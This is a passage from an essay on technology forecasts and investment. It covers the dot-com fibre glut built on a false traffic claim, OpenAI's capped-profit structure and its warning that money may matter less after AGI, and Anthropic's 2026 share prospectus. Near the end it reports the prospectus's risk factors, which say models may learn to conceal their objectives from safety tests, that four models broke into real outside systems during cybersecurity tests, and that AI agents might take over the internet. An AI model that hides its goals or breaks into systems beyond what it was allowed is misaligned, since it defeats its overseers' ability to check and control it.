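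People who needed investors' money told them that internet traffic was doubling rapidly. James Crowe, who ran the fibre company Level 3, cited this growth to financial analysts in 2000 as proof that the supply of fibre could not possibly meet demand. Jack Grubman, an analyst at the bank Salomon Smith Barney, had recommended Level 3 in 1998, arguing that "no matter how much bandwidth is available, it will get used". According to Dreazen, analysts and bankers earned millions by helping such companies raise funds. Their statements alone gave investors little reason to believe them, but the official report made them sound like common knowledge.

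### One doubling a year

Coffman and Odlyzko, two researchers at WorldCom's rival AT&T, estimated in *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (1998) that traffic was roughly doubling each year.

No one published a total for internet traffic, so Coffman and Odlyzko estimated it from partial data. About 20 million American households had internet accounts and spent an average of 25 hours a month online, downloading roughly 5,000 bits per second. That comes to about 1,000 terabytes a month, and office users probably added at least as much again. As a check, they used published statistics from the public exchange points where networks hand traffic to one another, which were carrying about 1,200 terabytes a month at the end of 1997. They guessed that half of all backbone traffic never left a single company's network and that 40% of the rest crossed at private exchanges. The public exchanges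 would then carry 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, of the total, so the total was about 4,000 terabytes a month. The same method gave 1,800 terabytes a month for the middle of 1996.

These numbers are rough, and the 30% guess could be well off. The growth rate is more reliable than the level, because an error in the share cancels out if the share stays about the same from year to year. Coffman and Odlyzko used "doubling" to mean any growth between 70% and 150% a year.

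Even with that much uncertainty, the two rates soon give very different results. In three years, a quantity that doubles annually grows 8-fold, while one that doubles every 100 days goes through almost 11 doublings and grows about 2,000-fold. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) estimates traffic on American backbones up to the end of 2000, and these estimates can be compared with the growth the claim would have required.

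| December | Estimated traffic (terabytes a month) | If traffic had doubled every 100 days from 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 2,500–4,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 31,000–50,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 390,000–630,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 4.9–7.9 million |

By the end of 2000 the claim overstated traffic by a factor of more than 200. Other estimates differed from Coffman and Odlyzko's, but not by nearly enough to support the claim. The consulting firm RHK thought traffic was growing by 200% a year. Larry Roberts, a pioneer of the internet's forerunner, gave some of the highest figures. According to Caslon Analytics, he reported that traffic was growing fourfold a year in early 2001, which other experts doubted. Even that was only about a third of the 12.5-fold annual growth that the 100-day claim implied.

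The capacity of UUNET's network does seem to have been growing that fast. *off-topic* (Odlyzko, 2010), a message to a mailing list for network engineers, lists what UUNET's people said and when. In a talk in May 2000, O'Dell claimed that capacity doubled every four months. In September, UUNET's chief operating officer told the Washington Post that internet usage had doubled every three months for five years. But at the end of the year, O'Dell wrote in an email that capacity was growing eightfold annually and traffic was only doubling. WorldCom later insisted that it had meant capacity all along. Vint Cerf, an early architect of the internet who worked there, called the figure an honest description of the demand the company saw from internet service providers.

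Cerf's defence shows how the forecast briefly seemed to confirm itself. Providers that expected explosive growth ordered more capacity, and UUNET could report those orders as explosive growth. In another exchange on the NANOG mailing list, Odlyzko summarised engineers' recollections that equipment shortages had delayed the response to the traffic surge of 1995 and 1996, so capacity surged in 1997 and 1998, which made the myth more credible. Merton's rumour-monger could likewise cite the bank's closure as proof, but withdrawals help to cause that closure, whereas ordering capacity does not make anyone use the internet.

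### Would traffic follow the fibre?

Many in the industry thought new capacity would attract new traffic, and "build it and they will come" was a slogan of the boom. If the traffic had come quickly enough, the forecast might have fulfilled itself. A few academic networks published enough data to test this. In May 1998 the British network JANET doubled the capacity of its link to the United States. It reported brisk use of the new line in a press release, but daily figures show that traffic rose by less than a third. Switzerland's academic network tripled the capacity of its American link in December 1998, when the old one was badly congested. Odlyzko, in *Internet growth*, found only a brief spurt in traffic before growth returned to its usual pace. Over nearly five years, traffic on the Swiss link grew by 88% a year while capacity grew by 165% a year. Universities may not be typical, but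 they had heavy users and suppressed demand, so new capacity should have attracted traffic there.

Meanwhile the carriers kept laying fibre. In June 2001, Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported that companies had spent $35 billion in two years and laid 100 million miles of it. Engineers had also learned to send many colours of light through the same strand, each carrying its own stream of data. Odlyzko, in *What caused the telecom crash*, calculated that between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, the length of American long-distance fibre grew about 5-fold and the capacity of each strand about 100-fold, so total potential capacity rose about 500-fold.

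Demand rose only about 4-fold. This is less than four annual doublings would give, because the internet was still a small part of the network. In 1997 it took up 10% of long-distance bandwidth, while telephone calls took up 45% and companies' private data lines another 45%. If those three uses grew by 100%, 10% and 40% a year, then after four years a network of 100 units would need

10 × 2⁴ + 45 × 1.1⁴ + 45 × 1.4⁴ ≈ 160 + 66 + 173 = 399.

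The builders were therefore wrong both to believe in an impossible growth rate for the internet and to apply it to the whole network.

Capacity had outgrown demand by a factor of 125, or about seven doublings. At the claimed rate, traffic would have closed that gap in 700 days. At one doubling a year it would take seven years, and companies that had borrowed to build could not wait that long. The practical gap was smaller, because the 500-fold figure counts what the fibre could carry with the best equipment at each end, and much of that equipment had not been bought. Dreazen reported in 2002 that only 2.7% of the installed fibre was in use. Prices had fallen by an average of 65% in each of the previous two years, to about an eighth of their starting level. Most of the long-distance data carriers had filed for bankruptcy. Level 3's shares had lost more than 95% of their value, and WorldCom,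 where the traffic forecast had originated, was failing amid more than $7.4 billion of accounting irregularities.

Odlyzko estimated that $150 billion was wasted on unnecessary networks in the United States and $50 billion elsewhere, according to The Economist, as cited in TaoSecurity's blog post *Words Matter* (2003). Even people who knew the 100-day claim was false had trouble finding its source. The same post attributed the figure to a telephone interview with a market researcher, but the Commerce Department's endnotes cite that interview for a forecast of online car sales.

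Some analysts disputed that there was a glut. *As fiber optics companies fall, analysts question if glut to blame* (Fordahl, 2002) reported their view that most long-distance routes were filling up quickly, that fast connections to homes and businesses were still scarce, and that the new carriers had failed because they pursued growth at any cost. The point about homes is a good one, because a household with a slow modem could not send much traffic however much fibre lay between cities. The chip roadmap had set targets for every stage of production, but the traffic forecast mostly drew money into long-distance networks, where more fibre was of little use until local connections improved.

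Competition made the carriers' overspending worse. More than a dozen companies built fibre networks. Unlike the ten investors, who improve one another's chances, these companies competed for the same traffic, so each new network reduced what the others could charge. Kevin Werbach, a former official at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told Dreazen that nobody had forced them to build so many redundant networks. Some of the companies would probably have failed even if traffic had grown twelvefold a year.

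The fibre outlasted many of its owners. Carriers that came out of bankruptcy without their debts could charge less than those still repaying loans. Level 3 survived with $500 million from a group led by the investor Warren Buffett and began buying weaker rivals. Google was acquiring unused fibre by the middle of the decade, and online video eventually brought the heavy traffic that carriers had promised their shareholders for 2000. The network's later users and the companies that bought it cheaply gained the most from it. This resembles a late correction in Caballero's model.

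### What an observer could have checked

Nobody in 1982 could have shown the Fifth Generation forecast to be false, because it was about the 1990s. The claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days described the present, so anyone could have tested it with a calculator and public figures.

Odlyzko tests the version of the claim in which traffic doubled every three months. At the end of 1994, when the American government still ran the main backbone and measured it well, traffic was about 15 terabytes a month. Six years of doubling at that rate would multiply this by almost 17 million. Even with a generous estimate of 500 million users, each would have to average 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most users had modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

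In early 1998 John Sidgmore, who ran WorldCom's internet business, said in the same interview that its revenue was doubling every year and that the bandwidth of UUNET's links was growing tenfold every year. If customers were using all that bandwidth, prices would have had to fall by about four-fifths every year, but Coffman and Odlyzko saw no sign that they had fallen at all.

Several consulting firms did check, and published estimates close to one doubling a year. A trade magazine's cover story, "The Coming Bandwidth Bubble Burst", summarized by HispanicAd, warned that undersea cables with 70 times the capacity then in use were about to open. These warnings had little effect, partly because carriers treated their traffic figures as trade secrets. According to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery*, market analysts therefore had to estimate the total from incomplete and sometimes inaccurate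 data. Incentives probably mattered more. Odlyzko told Dreazen, "The times were good, so why question it?" Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the FCC, wrote in a book published in 2000 that data traffic had been doubling every 90 days. Two years later he told Dreazen that there was "just no way" there had been enough traffic to justify the networks.

A sceptic of the Fifth Generation would have had to watch the project as it went along. The most useful test was to run the same reasoning program every year on the Japanese machine and on an ordinary computer of the same price, and see whether the gap was growing or shrinking. Another was to ask whether the participating Japanese computer makers planned to sell anything based on the work. Neither test would have settled the matter in 1983, when Washington committed its money, but other governments could have learned from either one, well before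 1992, that they had less to fear than they thought.

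## OpenAI's warning to investors that money may lose its role

OpenAI predicts that AGI will create enormous wealth, but it also warned its investors in writing that they might never see a profit and that money might matter less after AGI. The fibre carriers, by contrast, raised money by telling investors that demand was certain.

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a charity, with a pledge of $1 billion from Elon Musk, one of its founders. In a court filing from a later dispute with Musk, OpenAI (2025) explained why it had needed more money. Its researchers had found that their software for playing the video game Dota kept improving as they gave it more computing power, and they concluded that progress toward AGI would cost billions of dollars a year. In 2018 three other founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, estimated that developing AGI would take $10 billion. That was far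 too low, since OpenAI's funding round of April 2025 alone was worth up to $40 billion, but even $10 billion was more than donors were likely to give.

### A profit with a ceiling

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit partnership under the charity's control, which OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company. Investors in the first round could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and the charity would own everything above that. OpenAI expected to lower the cap in later rounds as it made progress. It also predicted that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff.

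OpenAI did not yet have a business to show investors. It intended to develop technology, not commercial products, and hoped to work out how to earn a return "only once we've created safe AGI". Every investor and employee had to sign an agreement that put the charity's mission ahead of their own financial stake. The paperwork opened with a large purple box warning that the partnership "may never make a profit" and had no obligation to make one. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) reproduces the notice.

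The better-known warning comes from the operating agreement of a second company, OpenAI Global, LLC, in which Microsoft held a minority stake. OpenAI wrote that investors would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". OpenAI formed this company in December 2022, and the 2019 notice that Aprill and colleagues reproduce has no such sentence, so investors may not have seen the warning in writing before December 2022. Altman had made part of the point in 2019, when he told Musk that all the investors understood "they should never expect a profit", according to *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense*.

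### A licence that ended at AGI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, in a deal that also supplied computing power. Willison (2026) reports in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that OpenAI said in July 2019 it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. OpenAI's board had the power to decide when the company had achieved AGI, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*.

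In 2023, the columnist Matt Levine imagined an outcome in which OpenAI builds a benevolent superintelligence, its board gives investors a cheque for their capped return, and soon nobody needs any Microsoft products.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves a lot of room for argument in a contract worth billions. In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test in 2023. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profit owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This protected Microsoft, because OpenAI's board could no longer end the licence by declaring AGI before OpenAI was able to pay those investors in full. But the test fits badly with OpenAI's warning that money may lose its role, because companies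 that define AGI by profit presumably expect money to still matter when it arrives.

### The end of the cap and the clause

In May 2025 Altman wrote that the profit cap had "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but no longer did, now that several companies were pursuing AGI. Investors had also been pressing for a change. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* cites reports that investors in the last two funding rounds could demand back their $26.6 billion, plus interest, if OpenAI did not loosen the nonprofit's control by certain deadlines.

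OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all owners now hold ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors. It has 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion at the time, and will receive more if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Fortune (2025) put Microsoft's 27% at about $135 billion. Employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%. *Our structure* no longer mentions donations or the future role of money.

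Under the new terms, the charity gains if OpenAI is an ordinary success but gives up most of what it would have received in the outcomes OpenAI's founders predicted. Suppose that the investors' caps would have added up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI eventually pays out $10 trillion in total, the charity would have received $9 trillion under the old terms, and its 26% stake would bring it $2.6 trillion under the new ones, plus whatever the extra shares add. If OpenAI pays out only $500 billion, the charity would have received nothing under the old terms and would receive $130 billion under the new ones.

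*The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* quotes Bret Taylor, the chair of the board, welcoming "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", but describes the end of the caps as an enormous loss. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued a fair exchange would have left the charity with more than half the shares. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz quotes a calculation based on the economist Anton Korinek's models. By that calculation, OpenAI would be worth $30.9 trillion after AGI, and Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that under the old terms.

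Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million, sued over its turn toward profit. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late and the judge dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

The AGI clause disappeared in two stages. From October 2025, an independent panel of experts had to confirm any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's models through 2032 even if they counted as AGI. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* announced that Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this phrase to mean the clause no longer applies.

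### Why anyone would buy the shares

Consider an investor in 2019 who puts $1 million into OpenAI and thinks it has a 2% chance of building AGI and paying the full 100 times. Otherwise the investment is lost. The expected payout is

0.02 × 100 × $1 million = $2 million,

or twice the stake. Now suppose that money would keep its value in only half of the outcomes in which OpenAI succeeds. The useful payout falls to 0.02 × 0.5 × 100 × $1 million, which is $1 million, and the investor can expect only to break even.

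If money loses its value, however, a bank deposit loses its value too. The table compares the two, ignoring interest.

| If OpenAI builds AGI, money keeps its value | Expected value of $1m in OpenAI | Expected value of $1m in the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Always | $2.00m | $1.00m |
| Half the time | $1.00m | $0.99m |
| Never | $0 | $0.98m |

The warning barely affects the deposit, which is useful mainly in the 98% of cases where OpenAI fails, but it halves the value of the OpenAI stake, which pays only in the other 2%. An investment in AGI is therefore unusually exposed to the possibility that AGI makes money useless.

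Investors still had several reasons to buy. Some might have thought the warning was mistaken. Others might have expected OpenAI to become a profitable software company without ever reaching AGI. A 10% chance of a tenfold return from such a company adds $1 million to every row, which makes the investment slightly better than the bank even if AGI would make money worthless. Such a return was hard to count on in 2019, when OpenAI had no plans for commercial products, and much easier to count on after ChatGPT.

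Some investors also wanted things other than a return. The charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, was one of the first to invest, and was presumably not put off by being told to view its investment in "the spirit of a donation". Microsoft gained a large customer for its computing services and a licence to sell what OpenAI made.

### Whether capital would still count

Altman has described the economy after AGI in different ways. In his 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything", he asked readers to imagine housing, food and education halving in price every two years, as computing had. He expected AI to take over more work and shift power from labour to capital. To counter this, he proposed an annual tax on large companies, payable in shares, and on privately held land, with the proceeds going to every adult. That plan would help people only if shares and money still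 had value.

Two years later Altman told Forbes that if AGI "really truly fully happens", he could "imagine all these ways that it breaks capitalism". Al-Sibai's *OpenAI CEO Says His Tech Is Poised to "Break Capitalism"* quotes him as saying in the same interview that he loves capitalism and hopes people will find something better. His remark about breaking capitalism is compatible with the essay if he meant that people could no longer live on wages, but it is closer to the donation warning if he meant that ownership would stop mattering.

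Many people who take AGI seriously expect it to make capital matter more. Today money buys machines more easily than talent, because exceptional people are rare, hard to identify and often unwilling to work for whoever pays most. If AI could do their work, anyone with enough money could run as many copies of the best worker as they could afford. Everyone else would lose their wages and much of their bargaining power, and governments would no longer depend on an educated workforce. If AI also gave everyone equally good investment advice, existing fortunes would all grow at about the same rate, and the distribution of wealth when AGI arrived could become permanent.

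*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a post by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, replies to an essay that made this case and gives eight reasons to doubt it. The first is that AI might kill everyone. Another is that superintelligent machines might rule so benevolently that property no longer matters. Alexander thinks this unlikely, since a company would have to let its AI follow its own moral judgement instead of the company's orders. He finds taxation much more plausible. Voters who tolerate billionaires for the sake of economic growth may be less tolerant of immortal ones who no longer contribute anything, and a high enough wealth tax would eventually even out fortunes.

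Few of his reasons support OpenAI's warning. He suggests that people might run out of things to buy, apart from prestige goods such as land on Earth, or might move into virtual worlds where they could have whatever they liked. But taxes, large families and the settlement of other planets would change who holds wealth without making it useless. Money still matters a great deal in one of his examples, where everyone receives a basic income of $50,000 and investments grow a thousandfold in a year. Someone who invests half of that income has $25 million a year later, while a friend who spends it all has only the next $50,000. Inequality might then be mainly between people alive at the start and those born later.

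OpenAI claimed only that the role of money would be hard to predict, which is a much weaker claim than that money will become worthless. Alexander's list shows how many different outcomes are possible. For money to become worthless, goods would have to be nearly unlimited, or someone other than their owners would have to decide who gets them. Even great abundance has limits, and prices are a familiar way to divide up scarce goods.

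### Saving for a share of the machines

If wealth on the day AI arrives decides who benefits from it, people have a reason to accumulate wealth beforehand. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models this race. In his model, transformative AI raises productivity growth from 1.8% to 30% a year and replaces all human labour. The total amount of labour stays the same, but AI now does it, and each household receives the earnings of a share of the AI workers that depends on its wealth. With two households, the first household's share is

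*k*₁^*λ* / (*k*₁^*λ* + *k*₂^*λ*),

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two households' capital and *λ* measures how strongly wealth affects the division. If *λ* is 0, the households get equal shares whatever they own. If *λ* is 1, shares are proportional to wealth. A household with $110,000 then gets 52.4% of the AI workers when its neighbour has $100,000. If *λ* is 2, it gets 54.8%.

Each household can gain by saving more than its neighbour, but if both save an extra $10,000, each still gets half, despite consuming less. Maresca compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

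The race also raises interest rates. Only capital, such as machines and buildings, counts toward a household's share of the AI workers. A household that buys bonds instead gets a smaller share, so it wants a higher interest rate to compensate. The extra interest grows with the chance that AI arrives soon, with *λ*, and with the future earnings of the AI workers. Meanwhile, the ordinary return on capital falls because households have accumulated so much of it.

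Maresca ran the model with two sets of beliefs about when AI will arrive, one based on AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimates and the other on forecasts from the website Metaculus. The table gives the one-year interest rate at the start.

| Effect of wealth on shares (*λ*) | Cotra's dates | Metaculus dates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 3.05% | 3.07% |
| 1 (proportional) | 9.85% | 16.34% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 17.70% |
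| 4 | 10.87% | 18.51% |

Most of the increase comes from wealth mattering at all, and making it matter more adds little. The Metaculus dates produce higher one-year rates because more of their probability falls in the next few years.

The exact figures deserve little weight. They require households to save about 80% of output, which Maresca calls extreme. All his households start with the same wealth and hold the same beliefs, which he took from people who follow AI closely. Most families have never considered the matter, and many could not save much more if they did. The direction of the effect is more plausible than its size, and Maresca looked for the effect in the bond market in a later paper.

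Maresca also assumes that investment does not affect when AI arrives, although he acknowledges that it probably does. If it does, some of the extra saving could pay for research and data centres and bring AI sooner. The saving would then be less wasteful than the prisoner's dilemma implies, and the belief that capital will matter after AGI could help make the forecast of AGI come true.

OpenAI's warning would have the opposite effect if everyone believed it, making AGI harder to finance. A household that expects money to lose its role has good reason to spend it now, which leaves less to invest in AI. The nearest case in the model is *λ* = 0, where wealth does not affect anyone's share. Households in that case expect to be much richer later, so for the first 5 to 12 years they consume more than the economy produces and run down their capital.

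### Why OpenAI might have written it

Most of the notice is there for legal protection. OpenAI's charity could keep its tax exemption while taking private investment, as long as it stayed in control and the business served its charitable purpose. Aprill and colleagues found that the charity went further than the rules required by telling the tax authorities that the partnership had to put that purpose ahead of profit for its investors. Investors who had signed the purple notice would also have found it hard to complain if the board spent all the revenue on research. But the sentence about money adds little to this protection, because the company had already warned that it "may never make a profit".

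The simplest explanation is that OpenAI meant the warning sincerely. Its founders had talked about AGI since 2015, and they designed the cap on investors' returns for a company that might become too rich for its investors to own. Altman once said that if OpenAI built AGI it might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", roughly everything that anyone could ever reach. People who thought this possible might well have doubted that shares would be worth much afterwards. Yet OpenAI also accepted a test for AGI based on profit, so its leaders cannot have been confident that money would stop mattering.

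A third possibility is that OpenAI wrote the warning for recruits and believers, to show that it cared more about its mission than about money. The 2019 announcement ended with an invitation to apply for jobs. However, the notice at the front of the agreement for Aestas, LLC (2023), the company through which employees held their stakes, omits the donation sentence and warns only that there may never be a profit. Employees earned their stakes over four years, and those who left lost them unless they signed away any legal claims against the company within 60 days. Companies do not usually write such terms for something they expect to be worthless. In November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman, almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Aprill and colleagues remark that the threat might have meant more if those employees had not stood to gain from a valuation of $80 billion to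 $90 billion.

The warning may have been a sales pitch, since saying that a product could make money obsolete is a very large claim for that product. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that the promise of AGI sustains investment in the computing power that the largest companies need. It quotes the journalist Brian Merchant, who wrote in his report *AI Generated Business* that for companies such as OpenAI, AGI became "central to their marketing efforts". The institute argues that warnings of catastrophe have the same effect, because they too present AI as all-powerful. It compares the result to the failed Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s.

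AI Now is right about the incentive, and OpenAI has certainly used AGI to raise money. But AI Now also relied on an early 2025 survey in which 76% of AI researchers doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce AGI, and on the claim that existing models were shallow. That part of its case has become less convincing. There is also little sign that the sentence about money attracted investment. It appeared in a legal agreement and on a page about corporate structure, and OpenAI left it off the new version of that page in 2025, when it needed more capital than ever. Altman's interviews reached investors much more effectively. The most likely explanation is that lawyers wanted most of the notice, and that the founders believed the sentence about money, or at least thought it might be true.

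The drafts would be the best evidence. If outside lawyers proposed the sentence and the founders merely accepted it, legal protection would be the better explanation. Emails from 2022 in which the founders worried about how to treat investors fairly after AGI would be evidence that the warning was sincere. If OpenAI featured the sentence in investor presentations or job offers, it was probably meant to persuade investors or recruits. It would also help to know whether OpenAI repeats the warning in a prospectus for a public share sale, where a misleading statement can lead to lawsuits. Anthropic published such a prospectus in 2026.

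### What the statements cost

Altman's remark about breaking capitalism was cheap talk, since it committed him to nothing.

The profit cap does not show that OpenAI believed in AGI, even though it looks like a financial sacrifice. A founder who thought AGI impossible would expect to lose nothing by giving up returns above 100 times the investment. The cap was a sacrifice only for someone who expected AGI and wanted to keep the proceeds. Until OpenAI abolished it, the cap was therefore better evidence of public spirit than of belief in the forecast.

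The AGI clause is better evidence of what OpenAI believed. Keeping AGI out of Microsoft's licence was worth something to OpenAI only if it thought it might build AGI, and Microsoft would presumably have paid more for a licence without the exception. How much more is unclear, since Microsoft may not have taken AGI seriously in 2019. It clearly did by 2025, when it secured access to any AGI models OpenAI builds before the end of 2032. According to Transformer, Altman is reportedly taking no shares in the restructured company. That would be a much smaller sacrifice for someone who believes the warning than for someone who expects AGI but thinks money will keep its role.

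Investors wanted the cap on their returns removed, even though it would limit them only if OpenAI succeeded on a huge scale. One of them, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, spoke of making OpenAI a more traditional investment "so we're not capped on our upside". Later investors had probably accepted lower caps, which they might have reached without AGI. But an investor who expected AGI to make money meaningless would have had little reason to bargain over the largest payouts. Most of the people financing OpenAI seem to have believed the forecast of great wealth and ignored the accompanying warning about money.

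## Anthropic's 2026 share prospectus

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, filed a prospectus for its first public sale of shares. The document described the company's business, finances and risks to anyone with a brokerage account who might buy them, whereas OpenAI's warning about the role of money went to private investors who had accepted unusual terms.

### What the law adds to a forecast

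*Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) explains that the modern prospectus developed in response to the railway manias. In the United States, the Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable for any important false statement or misleading omission in the papers it files for a share offering. Buyers do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic sold its shares at $83. If they were worth $50 when buyers sued under the Act, the buyers could claim up to $33 a share, or about $37 billion on all the shares in the offering. Anthropic could reduce that sum by showing that something other than the false statement or omission had caused the fall.

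In 1995 Congress created a "safe harbour" for forecasts by companies that are already listed. Investors generally cannot win damages over such a forecast if the company labelled it as a forecast and warned of what might make it wrong. The statute expressly excludes initial public offerings, so Anthropic could not rely on it.

A forecast can be wrong without being illegal. In a 2015 case involving the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a share-offering filing is not false just because it turns out to be wrong, though it can mislead if the company leaves out facts that undercut it. Courts also tend to disregard vague enthusiasm, and specific warnings can excuse a forecast they accompany. The legal risk is therefore greatest for statements of present fact, such as revenue or the result of an internal study, and smallest for grand statements about the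 future.

### The sale and the accounts

Anthropic amended its filing on 2 November to add third-quarter results. On 18 November the US Securities and Exchange Commission declared the filing effective, and Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had earlier suggested. *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the price valued the company at $1.5 trillion and made the sale the largest initial offering on record. Trading began on the Nasdaq the next day, and the price rose (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Anthropic (2026) announced that by the time the offering closed on 20 November, the banks had used their option to buy another 147 million shares. At $83 each, the shares sold for a total of about $93.5 billion. Anthropic received all but about $2 billion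 of this, before fees.

The table combines figures from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) with growth rates from press reports collected in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). The first-quarter amounts are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter amounts.

| 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7bn | 132% | −$1.7bn |
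| April–June | $11.6bn | 144% | +$1.0bn |
| July–September | $17.0bn | 47% | −$0.6bn |

Revenue in the third quarter was twelve times that of a year earlier. Anthropic attributed its return to a loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Its net losses were much larger, at $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, mainly because of a $72.4 billion accounting adjustment that reflected the company's rising value.

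The largest figures in the filing are for compute that Anthropic has committed to buy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put these commitments at roughly $800 billion in the October version. A week later the total was $895.4 billion, spread over about two decades. About $69.8 billion of it falls due within twelve months and nearly half by the end of 2030, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), an investment firm's commentary. Anthropic can cancel some of the contracts, and others depend on conditions that suppliers have yet to meet; together these account for $213.8 billion. The total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

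### Miracles and "closing the loop"

Anthropic told investors that AI is "one of the most consequential technologies in human history" and could begin an "age of miracles". Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*, notes that the promised benefits range from shorter queues at vehicle-licensing offices to possible cures for cancer. Among the risks, Anthropic listed that AI could concentrate wealth and power within and between countries, which is close to the common forecast that income will shift to the owners of the machines.

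The more specific forecast is that AI will help to build its successors. If a model can write code, run experiments and train a better model, the better model could then do the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay published in June 2026, calls the stage at which agents can build and train models themselves "closing the loop" and gives its date only as "20XX?". Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

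In the prospectus, Anthropic says that its models "increasingly perform our research", including its safety research. Mowshowitz considers automating AI research the core of the business plan, and reads Anthropic as claiming that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. Anthropic went further in a passage added in the November amendment and quoted by Rijo, saying that, based on its internal estimates and expectations for future models, it "may imminently meet" its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". That definition comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and meeting it would trigger extra safety requirements.

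If Anthropic is right, the capability step becomes easier to buy. Chip makers kept up with Moore's law by employing 18 times as many researchers, who took years to train. A developer whose models can do research could add researchers by renting more chips, so money raised on a forecast would turn into research effort much faster. But eight times as much code may not produce eight times as much progress, because experiments also need compute and writing more code does not necessarily lead to better ideas about what to try.

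### Are the warnings extreme or muted?

Anthropic warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned that increasingly autonomous systems could cause large-scale harm without human intervention, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Anthropic added that its ability to measure whether models are safe may decline as they learn to conceal their objectives. It disclosed that four of its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, though it found no evidence that they were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

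Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called the prospectus's risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings. They run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the prospectus of Facebook's owner, Meta. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page document, compared with 38 in SpaceX's, which has more than 250 pages. A month before the filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* had imagined a risk factor much like the real ones, offering "no guarantee that the company's products will not precipitate the collapse of civilization".

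The length of the risk disclosures is weaker evidence than their content, since Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, used 50,400 words to describe its own risks. Mowshowitz examined the content and reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Mills. He found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated controlling AI as a mostly routine problem. In his view, the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible, and played down both the danger and what it would sacrifice for safety.

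Mills was comparing Anthropic with other companies, while Mowshowitz was comparing it with its leaders' earlier statements. The table shows some of those statements beside the prospectus.

| Subject | Earlier public statements | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Amodei: a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity | AI "could pose" existential risks |
| AI building its successor | Co-founder Jack Clark: over 60% likely by the end of 2028 | Models do a growing share of research, and progress may soon speed up dramatically |
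| AI acting on its own | Amodei: within 6 to 12 months, AI may be able to direct a swarm of agents that takes over the internet | AI could take harmful actions at scale |
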